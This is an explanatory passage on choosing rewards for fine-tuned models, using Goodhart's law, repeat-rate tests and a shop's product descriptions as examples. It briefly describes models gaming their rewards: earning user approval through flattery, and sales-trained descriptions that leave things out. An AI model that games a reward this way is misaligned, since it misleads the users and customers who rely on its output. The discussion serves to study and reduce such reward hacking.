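A developer can make a fine-tuned model easier to predict by choosing a reward that depends only on the model's output. Johnston suggested measuring how prone an objective is to Goodhart's law by estimating what share of past successes came from the forcing set, the outputs that always succeed. A developer can find an upper limit on that share by testing past successes again. A program that compiled once will compile again under the same conditions, so the repeat rate is 100%. If she gives each book that persuaded its reader in the earlier example to a new reader, only about 14% will persuade again, so at most about 14% of the successes came from the forcing set. The true figure is 7%.

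A high repeat rate isn't enough on its own, because a reward model gives the same text the same score every time, but that score may be wrong. A user's approval depends on the user as well as the text, and the user may approve of flattery. Sales also depend on prices, competitors and what customers need that week. Long-run success is even harder to interpret, because nobody can rerun ten years of a company's history to find out whether its strategy was good or lucky. The designer would have few past successes to learn from, while a model trained in simulation could find strategies that no company has tried.

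A shop that wants better product descriptions could therefore reward accuracy and clarity, which it can check in the text, and use sales only to choose among, say, five finished versions. This would change the descriptions far less than training directly on sales could. But a competitor that trains on sales may sell more, at least until customers notice what the descriptions leave out.
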